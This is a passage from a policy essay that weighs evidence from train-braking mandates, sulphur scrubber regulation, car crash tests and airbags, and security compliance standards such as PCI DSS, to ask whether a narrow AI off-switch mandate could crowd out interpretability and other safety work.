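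Five of the 13 commuter railways that GAO interviewed made the opposite choice and put bridge repair and similar work ahead of PTC, at least for a while. A U.S. Senate hearing was told in 2018 that many of the railways most at risk of missing that year's deadline were commuter or other publicly subsidised lines. The extensions probably protected some maintenance by spreading the cost of PTC over more years, but passengers had to wait longer for it.

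In 2019 the commuter railways' trade association told a House subcommittee that its members had "had to divert funds" to PTC from other safety and infrastructure projects, including bridge replacements (APTA, 2019). The association was lobbying for federal money at the time. The survey it cited showed that many railways' repair needs far exceeded their capital budgets, but not that they had cancelled repairs because of PTC.

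PTC probably displaced some other spending at commuter railways, but this evidence doesn't show how much. The claims come from an interested party, but they are more credible because they fit the arithmetic. An agency whose PTC bill equalled several years of its capital budget had few other places to find the money. The evidence doesn't include a record of each agency's maintenance spending before and after the mandate, with PTC listed separately.

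Such a record would be hard to compile even now. Commuter railways don't have to report what they spend on running PTC, and most of those that answered a survey for GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) found this spending hard to separate from their other costs. Among the 17 that gave a full estimate for 2022, the median was about 4% of operating costs, and the highest was 12%. One agency had found that staff used its job codes less accurately as the codes became more detailed.

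The pandemic further complicates any comparison. Commuter train ridership plunged in 2020, just as the agencies were finishing their PTC systems, and Congress then gave public transport about $70 billion in relief. An agency's maintenance budget could have risen or fallen sharply in those years for reasons unrelated to PTC.

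## Sulphur scrubbers and the direction of research

The train-braking mandate used up money and specialists' time. A mandate can also change what researchers try to invent, which matters for interpretability because the field is still mostly research. U.S. rules on sulphur pollution from coal are a well-studied example.

Burning coal turns the sulphur in it into sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes the gas from a power plant's exhaust. In the most common type, the exhaust passes through a vessel where it meets wet limestone. The limestone binds the sulphur dioxide into a solid, which the plant can dump or sell as gypsum for wallboard.

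London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but American power stations began using them commercially only around 1970, as Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell recount in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005). Early models clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. A power company could instead buy lower-sulphur coal or have its coal cleaned before burning, which removes less than 30% of the sulphur.

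### A percentage that only scrubbers could meet

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant could comply just by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1979, after Congress amended the law, the EPA kept that limit and also required new plants to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise have produced, or at least 70% if that brought emissions below 0.6 pounds. The D.C. Circuit, which upheld the rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), wrote that nobody disputed that the 70% minimum required scrubbing.

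Suppose one new plant burns dirty coal that would give off 10 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million units of heat. It scrubs out 90% and emits 1 pound. A second new plant burns clean coal that gives off 1 pound without treatment. Their emissions are the same, but only the first plant complies with the 1979 rule.

According to Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Congress wanted to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. If every plant needed a scrubber anyway, power companies had less reason to switch to cleaner coal from elsewhere. The rule was formally a performance standard because it named no device, but it worked like a named-feature mandate.

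According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School argued in a 1980 article that the rule would needlessly cost consumers tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than other standards would.

Lowell Smith and Russell Randle, who had both worked on the issue at the EPA, objected in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* that the article mostly criticised a stricter proposal from 1978. The final rule let plants with low-sulphur coal use dry scrubbers, which remove less sulphur but cost less. The EPA's modelling projected that power plants would emit 14% less sulphur dioxide in 1995 under this rule than under the 1971 rule. It also suggested that a lower ceiling with a free choice of method would have cost about the same. These were forecasts, and Smith had managed one of the EPA's studies of the rule. The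 projections cast doubt on the claim of enormous waste, but the rule still favoured one technology.

### What the rules rewarded

The 1979 rule created a market for inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but it gave power companies little reason to pay for inventions that removed more sulphur once they had reached the required percentage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* also criticises this type of regulation for giving firms no incentive "to improve beyond required levels".

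In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and created tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and they could sell any they didn't use.

Suppose a plant would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber, and its scrubber removes 90% of that. An improvement that raises this to 95% would prevent another 500 tons of emissions a year. The plant gains nothing by buying it under the 1979 rule, but under the 1990 system it can sell 500 permits, which would bring in $50,000 a year at $100 each, roughly the level to which prices soon fell. An invention that cuts running costs by $50,000 a year is worth the same under either system.

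The contrast is weaker if regulators tighten a rule whenever the technology improves. In 1987 the EPA told companies applying for certain permits to start with the most stringent control available and justify anything weaker. A scrubber manufacturer could profit from that policy, but a power company that proved a better scrubber worked might then have to install one at its next plant, so it had a reason not to try. Popp mentions this possibility but doesn't test it.

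### Popp's test

If the incentives worked this way, patents from before 1990 should have made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more sulphur. Later patents could also have improved removal. Popp tested this with U.S. patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 and federal survey data on 180 scrubbers at coal plants. The survey recorded when each scrubber began operating, what share of the sulphur dioxide it removed and what it cost to run.

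He first turned the patents into a stock of knowledge for each year:

*K*ₜ = Σ *P*ₜ₋ₛ × e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1)))

Here *P*ₜ₋ₛ is the number of patents granted *s* years before year *t*. The second factor shrinks as a patent ages and becomes obsolete, and the third grows as the idea spreads. At these rates a patent counts most four years after the grant, with a weight of about 0.48. A second stock includes only patents granted from 1990 onwards, so that their effect can differ from that of earlier ones.

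Popp then estimated how a new scrubber's removal rate varied with the stock of knowledge in the year the scrubber started operating. He controlled for the regulations each plant faced, the price of low-sulphur coal and the sulphur content of the coal the scrubber was designed for. Regulations affect both patenting and the scrubbers that companies buy, which could create a misleading link between the two. He therefore replaced the actual stock of knowledge with the stock predicted from regulations, prices and a time trend. He analysed running costs in a similar way.

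| Estimated effect four years after a patent is granted | Patents before 1990 | Patents from 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in share of sulphur dioxide removed, per patent | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| The same for an average year's patents | 0.02–0.03 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Annual saving per scrubber, per patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

The earlier patents lowered operating costs but had no statistically significant effect on sulphur removal. Inventors obtained about 71 relevant patents a year between 1979 and 1991. At a saving of $4,077 a year per patent, one year's patents would cut the average scrubber's annual operating cost of about $3.05 million by about $290,000, or nearly 10%.

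This research was worth doing. Popp estimates that an average patent from before 1990 saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, while research spending was typically about $1.5 million per patent. The larger saving from later patents is less certain, because it disappears if he assumes that patents become obsolete slowly.

Popp tested whether the earlier inventions could have removed more sulphur but companies left them unused until permits made them worthwhile. He repeated the analysis assuming that patents had their greatest effect after 17 years, so that those from the late 1970s would matter most in the mid-1990s. An average year's patents from before 1990 still added only 0.08 percentage points to sulphur removal, compared with 2.77 for later ones.

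The removal rates themselves show a similar pattern. The table groups the 180 scrubbers by the federal rule that applied to them.

| Federal rule | Scrubbers | Remove less than 90% | Remove exactly 90% | Remove more than 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of these (older plants) | 33 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 1971 standard | 80 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 1979 standard | 41 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 1990 act | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

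Under the 1979 standard, the most common removal rate was exactly 90%. Of the 16 scrubbers below that level, 14 were at plants with emissions low enough to need only 70%. A third of the scrubbers at the older plants removed more than 90%, so the technology could do better than the 1979 standard required.

But only 26 scrubbers date from the permit era, and they may be unusual. Under the 1990 act, many companies switched to low-sulphur coal at most of their plants and installed a few very effective scrubbers at the rest, so some of the improvement may reflect where companies chose to use scrubbers. The stock of post-1990 knowledge also rises from a low level through the decade, so anything else that improved new scrubbers in those years could look like an effect of the patents.

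Popp's description of the later inventions as better for the environment is also open to question, because the permit system capped total emissions. When a better scrubber removed an extra ton, its owner could sell the spare permit to another plant, which could then emit that ton. Better scrubbers made the cap cheaper to meet, but total emissions would fall only if Congress lowered the cap or companies left permits unused.

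### The case for the earlier rules

Taylor and colleagues give the pre-1990 rules much more credit. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant U.S. patents a year. After Congress called for national standards in 1970, the number never fell below 76. The timing of laws and proposed laws accounts for 39% of the variation in these patent counts, while government research spending accounts for only 4%. One peak came in 1988, when inventors expected Congress to pass an acid rain law.

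Operating experience mattered as well as invention. At 88 plants with wet limestone scrubbers, running costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with such scrubbers doubled. Power companies at first put boiler staff in charge of scrubbers, and later hired or trained specialists in the chemistry.

The price of a new scrubber halved over about twenty years. Most of this improvement came before the 1990 act, and by 1989 the best wet scrubbers removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history doesn't support the claim that permit trading is better at encouraging innovation.

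Evidence from other countries also suggests that regulation leads to invention. *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies* (Popp, 2004) compared the United States, Japan and Germany and found that domestic inventors worked on pollution controls even when foreign inventors had already made considerable progress.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies find that patenting peaked before permit trading began and that scrubbers became cheaper to run under the earlier rules. They disagree about sulphur removal partly because they measure different things. Taylor and colleagues follow the technology as a whole, including the best equipment available and what operators learned by using it. Popp asks whether patents explain the performance of the scrubbers that companies installed.

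The best scrubbers of 1989 removed 95% of sulphur dioxide, but scrubbers from the 1970s and 1980s typically removed 80–90%, according to NESCAUM (2011), an association of air quality agencies in the north-eastern states. The rule gave most companies no reason to buy the better equipment.

The 1979 rule improved scrubber performance up to the level it required. After allowing for other differences, Popp estimates that removal rates were about 3.6 percentage points higher for scrubbers under the 1979 standard than for those under the 1971 standard. He attributes this gain to the rule, not to new patents. Average removal rose through the 1970s, levelled off under the 1979 standard and rose again in the 1990s.

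The studies conflict over whether permits were better for innovation. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of permits could argue that permits came too late to show their full effect, because scrubbers were already a mature technology. A 1998 study by Allen Bellas found no significant technological progress in scrubbers installed by 1992, while *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* (2005) found that those installed under the 1990 act were cheaper to buy. Nobody can observe what inventors would have done if permit trading had begun in 1979.

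### The research that the 1979 rule discouraged

Patents on coal cleaning grew quickly in the early 1970s, when a new plant could meet the federal standard by burning cleaned coal. They fell steeply after 1979, when a new rule required removing more sulphur than cleaning could remove by itself. The 1990 act made cleaned coal useful for compliance again, but patenting did not recover.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that researchers moved to technologies that could remove more sulphur, including dry scrubbers. Their expert interviews and analysis of conference papers support this. A companion article, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), concludes that strict rules focus invention "along certain technology pathways".

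This is better evidence of displacement than the railway forecasts, because it records what inventors did. But it has no comparison group, and it doesn't show that the public lost much. Smith and Randle estimated that cleaning cost $200 to $2,800 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed, depending on the coal, and that scrubbing cost about $330 to $1,030, though more research might have made cleaning cheaper or more effective.

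The permit system also affected the direction of research. It made low-sulphur coal the cheapest option for many plants, which eliminated the large market that manufacturers had expected for dry scrubbers.

The 1979 rule probably discouraged work on removing more sulphur compared with a permit system, but it crowded out very little compared with having no sulphur rules. Hardly anyone was patenting this technology before national regulation.

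### What this means for interpretability

An off-switch mandate could steer AI research in a similar way. Developers would pay for cheaper ways to pass the required shutdown test, but the law would not reward them for a switch that worked in harder cases or for interpretability tools that showed when to use it. The comparison fails in an important respect, because power companies had little use for scrubbers except to meet pollution rules, whereas AI laboratories pay for much interpretability research for their own reasons, such as finding faults in their models. An off-switch law would leave those reasons in place. The 1979 rule also made coal cleaning less useful for compliance, but an off-switch law would not do the same to interpretability. The greater risk is that laboratories would move interpretability researchers to work on the switch.

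## Car crash tests and airbags

The railway and scrubber cases lack a good comparison group. Cars provide a closer one, because a crash test can cover one front seat and leave out the other. The same company designs both sides of the car at the same time, so a large difference in how well they hold up suggests that the test influenced the design.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and gives them consumer ratings of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The frontal test that IIHS has run for three decades goes beyond the minimum standards, and a company can legally sell a car that does badly in it, according to Michigan Public's *A crash test is trying to help* (2026). The pressure to do well comes from buyers and from two awards, Top Safety Pick and the more demanding Top Safety Pick+.

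The ratings can therefore show whether companies concentrate on what a tester measures, but not how they respond to fines. Federal crash rules also cover both front seats, which limits how far a company can let protection on the passenger's side decline.

### One side of the car

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car going 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with the outer quarter of its front end, on the driver's side. A belted dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. The crash imitates a car clipping a tree or utility pole. Cars have trouble withstanding it because the barrier misses the main front structure, so the passenger compartment has to absorb much of the energy.

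Only three of the first 11 cars tested earned good or acceptable ratings, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2012). Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side results from the same test for seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

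| Model | Passenger's side | Structure compared with the driver's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but substantially more intrusion |
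| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, with 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, with 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened during the crash, which could have thrown a passenger out. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely.

Four of the seven models had much weaker structures on the side that IIHS didn't rate. The manufacturers of the Forester and the CX-5 probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only. An inspector who took off the bumper covers and compared the two sides would have missed this.

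The other three models are weaker evidence. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's side of any car.

IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. This was reasonable, since every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

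### Left behind or made worse

Manufacturers may have left the passenger's side as it was. The driver's-side test crowded out safety work there only if the passenger's side became worse than it would have been without the test.

The evidence favours the first. When the small overlap test began, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating on the driver's side and 40% earned a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Most manufacturers had evidently done little to prepare either side for this kind of crash, and without the test they would probably have kept neglecting both.

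IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the front end hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well enough for a good rating, so there was no obvious sign that Toyota had weakened the RAV4's passenger side while strengthening the driver's. Two cars are a small sample, though, and a better check would compare the passenger's side of the same model before and after the change.

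Countries that drive on the left run the older test with the driver on the right, so a company that sells the same model worldwide has a reason to make both sides strong. The small overlap test lacked this safeguard in 2016 because only one organisation ran it.

### When the passenger's side began to count

IIHS published its first passenger-side ratings in October 2017. Ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). IIHS required a good or acceptable rating for the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. It extended the requirement to the basic award for 2019 (IIHS, 2018).

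FenderBender (2018) reported in April that five of seven small SUVs had earned a good rating on the passenger's side, compared with one of seven in 2016. The two groups aren't a matched sample, so this is only a rough measure of progress. By March 2023, nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

There is some evidence that these ratings reflect real safety. IIHS researchers compared drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The crash data didn't identify small overlap crashes, so the benefit in those crashes is probably larger. The study covered only drivers, so it can't show how many passengers the later test saved.

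### The back seat

The gap between front and rear seats lasted much longer. From 1995 the moderate overlap test used a single dummy, in the driver's seat. Most vehicles did badly at first, but eventually all earned good ratings. Manufacturers also gave the front seats better belts, which tighten at the start of a crash and then let out a little webbing to protect the chest. In late 2022 fewer than half of new vehicles had them in the back, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022).

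In vehicles from the 2007 model year onwards, belted occupants in the rear have a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. This gap can arise without rear seats becoming more dangerous, if front seats become safer. Suppose the risk is 10 in the front and 7.3 in the rear, on some scale. If better design cuts the front-seat risk to 5 and nothing changes in the rear, the rear-seat risk goes from 27% lower than the front-seat risk to 46% higher.

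IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* attributes the shortfall to restraints improving only in the front, not to the back seat becoming less safe. If so, the back seat is another part that was not improved along with the rest of the car. Comparing rear-seat death rates in older and newer models would help check this, because a stiffer front end can make a car stop more abruptly and put more load on a simple belt.

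In December 2022, IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver in a crash test. The first 15 small SUVs tested this way had all earned good ratings in the original test, but in the new one only two were rated good and nine were rated poor.

Manufacturers have since improved many models, but progress is uneven. When both awards began to require good or acceptable rear-seat results in 2025, the number of winners fell to 48, from 71 at the same point a year earlier, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Top Safety Pick Winners Protect Back Seat Riders in 2025* (2025). IIHS (2026) reported that the number had risen to 63 by March 2026 under stricter rules, but that no minivan qualified, even though back seats matter more in minivans than in most vehicles because families use them.

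WBHM's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* reports that the Hyundai Sonata earned the lowest possible rating in 2023 because of its back seat. Hyundai then added new technology to the back seat, and the 2026 model won the higher award.

Nissan redesigned its Kicks for the 2025 model year, well after IIHS announced the new test, and the car still earned a poor rating. Nissan changed the rear belts in June 2026, which raised the rating to good, according to IIHS (2026). In the same round of results, from October 2026, the Toyota RAV4 was rated acceptable, its plug-in version marginal, and the Chevrolet Trailblazer and Audi Q3 poor. Audi had also changed its rear belts, but the lap belt still slipped off the dummy's pelvis, as Potter reports in *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS’s Updated Crash Test*.

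### How a legal test favoured forceful airbags

The U.S. government's legally required airbag test shows a more serious problem. Kahane (2006) describes the test in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a report for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers had to crash a car into a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour with dummies the size of an average man in both front seats, once with the dummies belted and once with them unbelted.

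The unbelted test made sense when the government adopted it. In the early 1980s fewer than 15% of people wore seat belts, and most people killed in crashes were not wearing one. But an unbelted man flies forward at nearly the car's original speed. To stop him before he hits the steering wheel or dashboard, an airbag has to fill with enough gas in less than 50 milliseconds, so some designs burst out with great force.

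The force of an opening airbag could kill anyone within two or three inches of it. Children slid forward when the driver braked before a crash, especially if they weren't wearing belts. Short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel, and a baby in a rear-facing seat in the front was always close to the passenger airbag.

Researchers showed in laboratory simulations in the 1970s that airbags could endanger people near them. NHTSA nevertheless concluded in 1980 that airbags would, on balance, give small children substantial protection. In 1991 it warned parents not to put rear-facing child seats in front of a passenger airbag, but its crash test still did not include a child dummy.

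NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 people killed by airbags in crashes they should otherwise have survived: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 lives over the same period, or about 95 for every person they killed. The airbag rule was a large success overall, but young children suffered much of the harm and got little of the benefit.

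Kahane measured how passenger airbags affected children by comparing deaths among child passengers with deaths among drivers in the same frontal crashes. For several years, many models had an airbag only for the driver. When manufacturers added one for the passenger, the driver's protection stayed much the same, so a change in the ratio of child passenger deaths to driver deaths mainly reflects the new airbag.

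| Age of child in the front seat | Child deaths per driver death, no passenger airbag | Original airbag | Airbag certified under the 1997 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 0.98 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| 6–10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 11–12 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| All ages 0–12 | 0.91 | 1.33 | 0.74 |

The original airbags raised the risk of death by 47% for children overall. The risk more than doubled for those aged one to five and more than tripled for babies. The increase for ages six to ten was not statistically significant. For ages 11 and 12, the airbags roughly halved the risk.

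### Whether the test was to blame

Passenger airbags made young children in the front seat less safe than they would have been without one, whereas protection on the untested side of the RAV4 had not fallen. This is crowding out in the sense that a design aimed at one safety goal reduced protection that the test didn't measure. But the airbag itself caused the harm, and there is no sign here that manufacturers took money or engineers away from other work on child safety. That diversion of resources is the form of crowding out that worries people about off-switch laws.

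It is also unclear how far the test forced manufacturers to build such powerful airbags. Ford told NHTSA in 1995 that passing the unbelted test with gentler airbags would be very difficult or impossible. But when NHTSA later put redesigned cars through a similar crash, only one of 13 driver dummies and one of 13 passenger dummies exceeded any injury limit. Most of the gentler airbags could probably have passed the old test, though manufacturers may have wanted a wider safety margin.

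In Australia, the Holden Commodore's original airbags were about as gentle as those that U.S. manufacturers later adopted, and limited data showed a low rate of serious injury among belted occupants. The unbelted test encouraged forceful airbags, but the lack of any test with a child-sized dummy may have mattered as much, because such a test would have given manufacturers a reason to look for a design that protected both children and unbelted adults.

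### The repair and the time it took

The first fix was to loosen the test. From March 1997, manufacturers could replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test, which slows the dummies more gradually. About 70% of vehicles sold in the 1998 model year used this option throughout the year, and 99% did by the start of the 1999 model year. Most manufacturers reduced the force of their airbags at the same time, and peak pressure fell by 13% on average.

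The risk of death in frontal crashes fell by 45% for children in the front seat. Per vehicle on the road, the newer airbags caused 83% fewer deaths in low-speed crashes than older airbags did in the same calendar years. Kahane found no significant change in the risk to drivers or to passengers aged 13 and over. For drivers, the plausible range ran from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. Manufacturers had therefore made children much safer with little or no added risk to adults.

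Parents also helped by moving young children to the back seat. After a public campaign began in October 1995, the share of child passengers under four who rode in the front fell from 26% to 8% by 2001. Kahane compared old and new airbags in the same years, which helps separate the effect of the redesign from the effect of this change in behaviour.

In 2000, NHTSA widened the test by adding dummies and injury limits to protect small women and young children (Federal Register, 2000). The rule also replaced the sled test with a new barrier crash. Manufacturers could meet the rule with sensors that turn the airbag off for a child or with an airbag that opens gently. They had until September 2006 to do so in all new vehicles.

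| What the original test left out | Original test | Wider test | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger's side in a small overlap crash | 2012 | 2017 | Virtually all tested vehicles good by 2023 |
| Back seat in a moderate overlap crash | 1995 | 2022 | Many models still fall short in 2026 |
| Children and small adults near an airbag | In use by the 1980s | 2000, fully in force in 2006 | Deaths caused by airbags fell from 52 in 1997 to two in 2007 |

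Extending the tests repaired much of the damage or neglect, although the 1998 redesign and moving children to the back seat explain much of the fall in airbag deaths. The delay led to more deaths. NHTSA counted 296 airbag deaths, 256 of them in crashes after 1995, the year it began its campaign. Many of the victims were in older cars that still had their original airbags.

An AI developer can update a model on its own servers much faster than drivers replace their cars, but it can't easily change copies that customers have downloaded. The yearly rule updates in the AI Kill Switch Act would also let CISA widen a narrow test without a new law, but the agency would first have to find out what the test missed. IIHS found this out for the passenger's side by crashing seven cars in a way that manufacturers had no reason to prepare for. A regulator could likewise occasionally test a shutdown that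 isn't on the standard list, such as stopping copies of a model that the developer uses only internally.

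## Security standards and data breaches

Computer attackers look for whatever a company has left unprotected, whereas cars hit trees and utility poles by accident. A security rule that covers only part of a network can therefore have worse results than a narrow crash test, because attackers can infer from the rule where the defences may be thin.

Much computer security regulation consists of lists of controls, which are required settings, devices or procedures, such as running antivirus software or closing the accounts of staff who leave. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is one such list. It isn't a law, but a shop has to follow it to accept the major credit cards. Visa led work on the first version in 2004, and a council set up by five card companies has run the standard since 2006.

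*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) counted 851 separate controls in the 2016 version. One to three assessors visit a company to check that the controls are in place. A company that fails may have to pay between $5,000 and $100,000 a month until it fixes the problem, and it may lose the right to process card payments if a breach follows.

Legislators sometimes write lists like this into law. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that gave businesses a defence against data-breach lawsuits if they had adopted suitable controls, such as a framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The employers that Edelman studied had to wait for courts to accept their grievance procedures, but Ohio's legislature granted the defence in advance, so a company there has a legal reason as well as a security reason to adopt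 the controls.

### The Target breach

In September 2013 an outside assessor found that the payment network of Target, one of the largest U.S. retailers, complied with PCI DSS. Two months later attackers broke in and stole about 40 million card numbers, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

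The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports, testimony and outside technical studies. A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker has to complete, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

The attackers began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that sent its bills through Target's network. They apparently infected Fazio's computers by email and stole its login. Fazio reportedly relied on free security software meant for consumers, which didn't check files in real time. From Target's billing system the attackers somehow reached the tills, probably because Target hadn't fully separated the two.

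| Date in 2013 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September | Assessor finds Target's payment network compliant; attackers steal Fazio's login at about this time |
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They try out card-stealing software on a small number of tills |
| About 28 November | Target's antivirus software detects suspicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Most tills now carry the software; attackers install a program to send the data out, which sets off urgent alerts |
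| 2 December | Attackers update the program, setting off more alerts, and data begins to leave |
| 12 December | The Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the software |

Target's first urgent alerts came on the weekend after Thanksgiving, about two days before the first loss of data. Its security staff didn't act on them, and they hadn't allowed the detection system to delete suspicious software automatically. The alert carried only a generic name, so staff may have taken it for a false alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff also failed to act on an early warning in June 2026. An assessor can easily confirm that a company has a detection system, but it is much harder to confirm that staff will respond to its alerts.

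The standard's scope also mattered. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. The billing system wasn't technically part of that network, and Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second factor, so a stolen password was probably enough to get in.

The certificate may also have been wrong, or out of date by November. The attackers may have used a default account that came with management software, and PCI DSS required companies to remove or change such accounts. If so, a supporter of the standard could fairly blame Target for not following it. Stevens and colleagues describe organisations that improve their security before an audit and then let it lapse until the next one.

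This evidence suggests hollow compliance and a badly drawn boundary, but not crowding out. Target had bought several layers of protection, and nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that it dropped other security work to earn the certificate. Some of its security staff had reportedly warned about weaknesses in the tills, so the certificate hadn't reassured everyone. One breach at a certified shop is weak evidence of how well certification works in general.

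### Changing passwords every three months

Some controls do little good even when a company follows them exactly. For decades many organisations made people choose a new password every few months, which would lock out a thief who had learned the old one. The rule made more sense when cracking a password could take months of computing.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether changing a password locks out someone who has stolen the old one. They obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change passwords every three months. After months of cracking, they had a usable old password for 7,752 accounts. They then tried to work out later passwords from earlier ones on the same account.

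People often choose a new password by making a small change to the old one, such as turning a 1 into a 2 or doubling an exclamation mark. The researchers listed 534 such changes and wrote a program that applied up to three in a row. The program learned the best order for trying them from four-fifths of the accounts, and the researchers tested it on the remaining fifth.

The program found the later password for 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds each on average. This rate applies to an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, for instance against a stolen encrypted file. Someone trying to log in to a live system usually gets only a few attempts. With a shorter list of 50 changes, the program found the password for 17% of accounts and needed fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded.

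The forced change still kept this particular program out of 59% of accounts in the first case and 83% in the second, though a better program would have broken into more. Password expiry therefore gave some protection against a thief who came back later with an old password, but it does nothing about the damage a thief can do on the first day. The study couldn't show whether frequent changes made people choose weaker passwords, because it had no similar accounts without the rule to compare.

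One result looks like crowding out on a very small scale. The researchers sorted the accounts into five groups by password strength. The program broke 54% of the weakest group and 22% of the next, but between 40% and 44% of each of the three strongest. The researchers suggested a possible explanation, which they said needed more tests: people who had taken trouble over one good password may have been unwilling to invent another three months later. In the earlier model this would be a positive *g*, because the required change and the harder task of choosing a strong password draw on the same patience.

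NIST first advised against routine password changes and then prohibited them for services that follow its rules. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password, and prohibit forced changes otherwise. They also require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection. Services must check each new password against a list of common, predictable or stolen ones.

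### Why the practice lasted

NIST's prohibition came 15 years after the North Carolina study. In the meantime, other rules still required passwords to expire, including the 2016 edition of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules for agencies that handle federal tax data. Stevens and colleagues point out that the IRS forced organisations to make a worse decision than they might have made on their own. A security manager who knew the research would still have had to enforce password changes or risk failing an inspection.

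Security advice can also rest on habit rather than evidence. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, then at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked colleagues why the agency was telling the public to change passwords. They replied that it must be good advice because the FTC changed its own every 60 days. Cranor then went to the agency's information officers, who asked for research. The North Carolina study was the most relevant she had.

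Even people who find a flaw in a standard may have nobody to report it to. Stevens and colleagues tried to report their findings to the IRS nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. Managers probably also feel safer keeping a control than dropping it, because they would have to explain dropping it if a breach followed, while few people would blame them for doing what the auditor expected.

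### Flaws that survive full compliance

Password expiry was one of 148 problems Stevens and colleagues found in three U.S. standards. Six researchers divided up the work and read the standards line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text required. They asked four experts who worked with the standards to check 49 of the problems. "Confirmed" in the table means an expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" means it could occur elsewhere.

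| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal tax data (IRS) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (one of several standards) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

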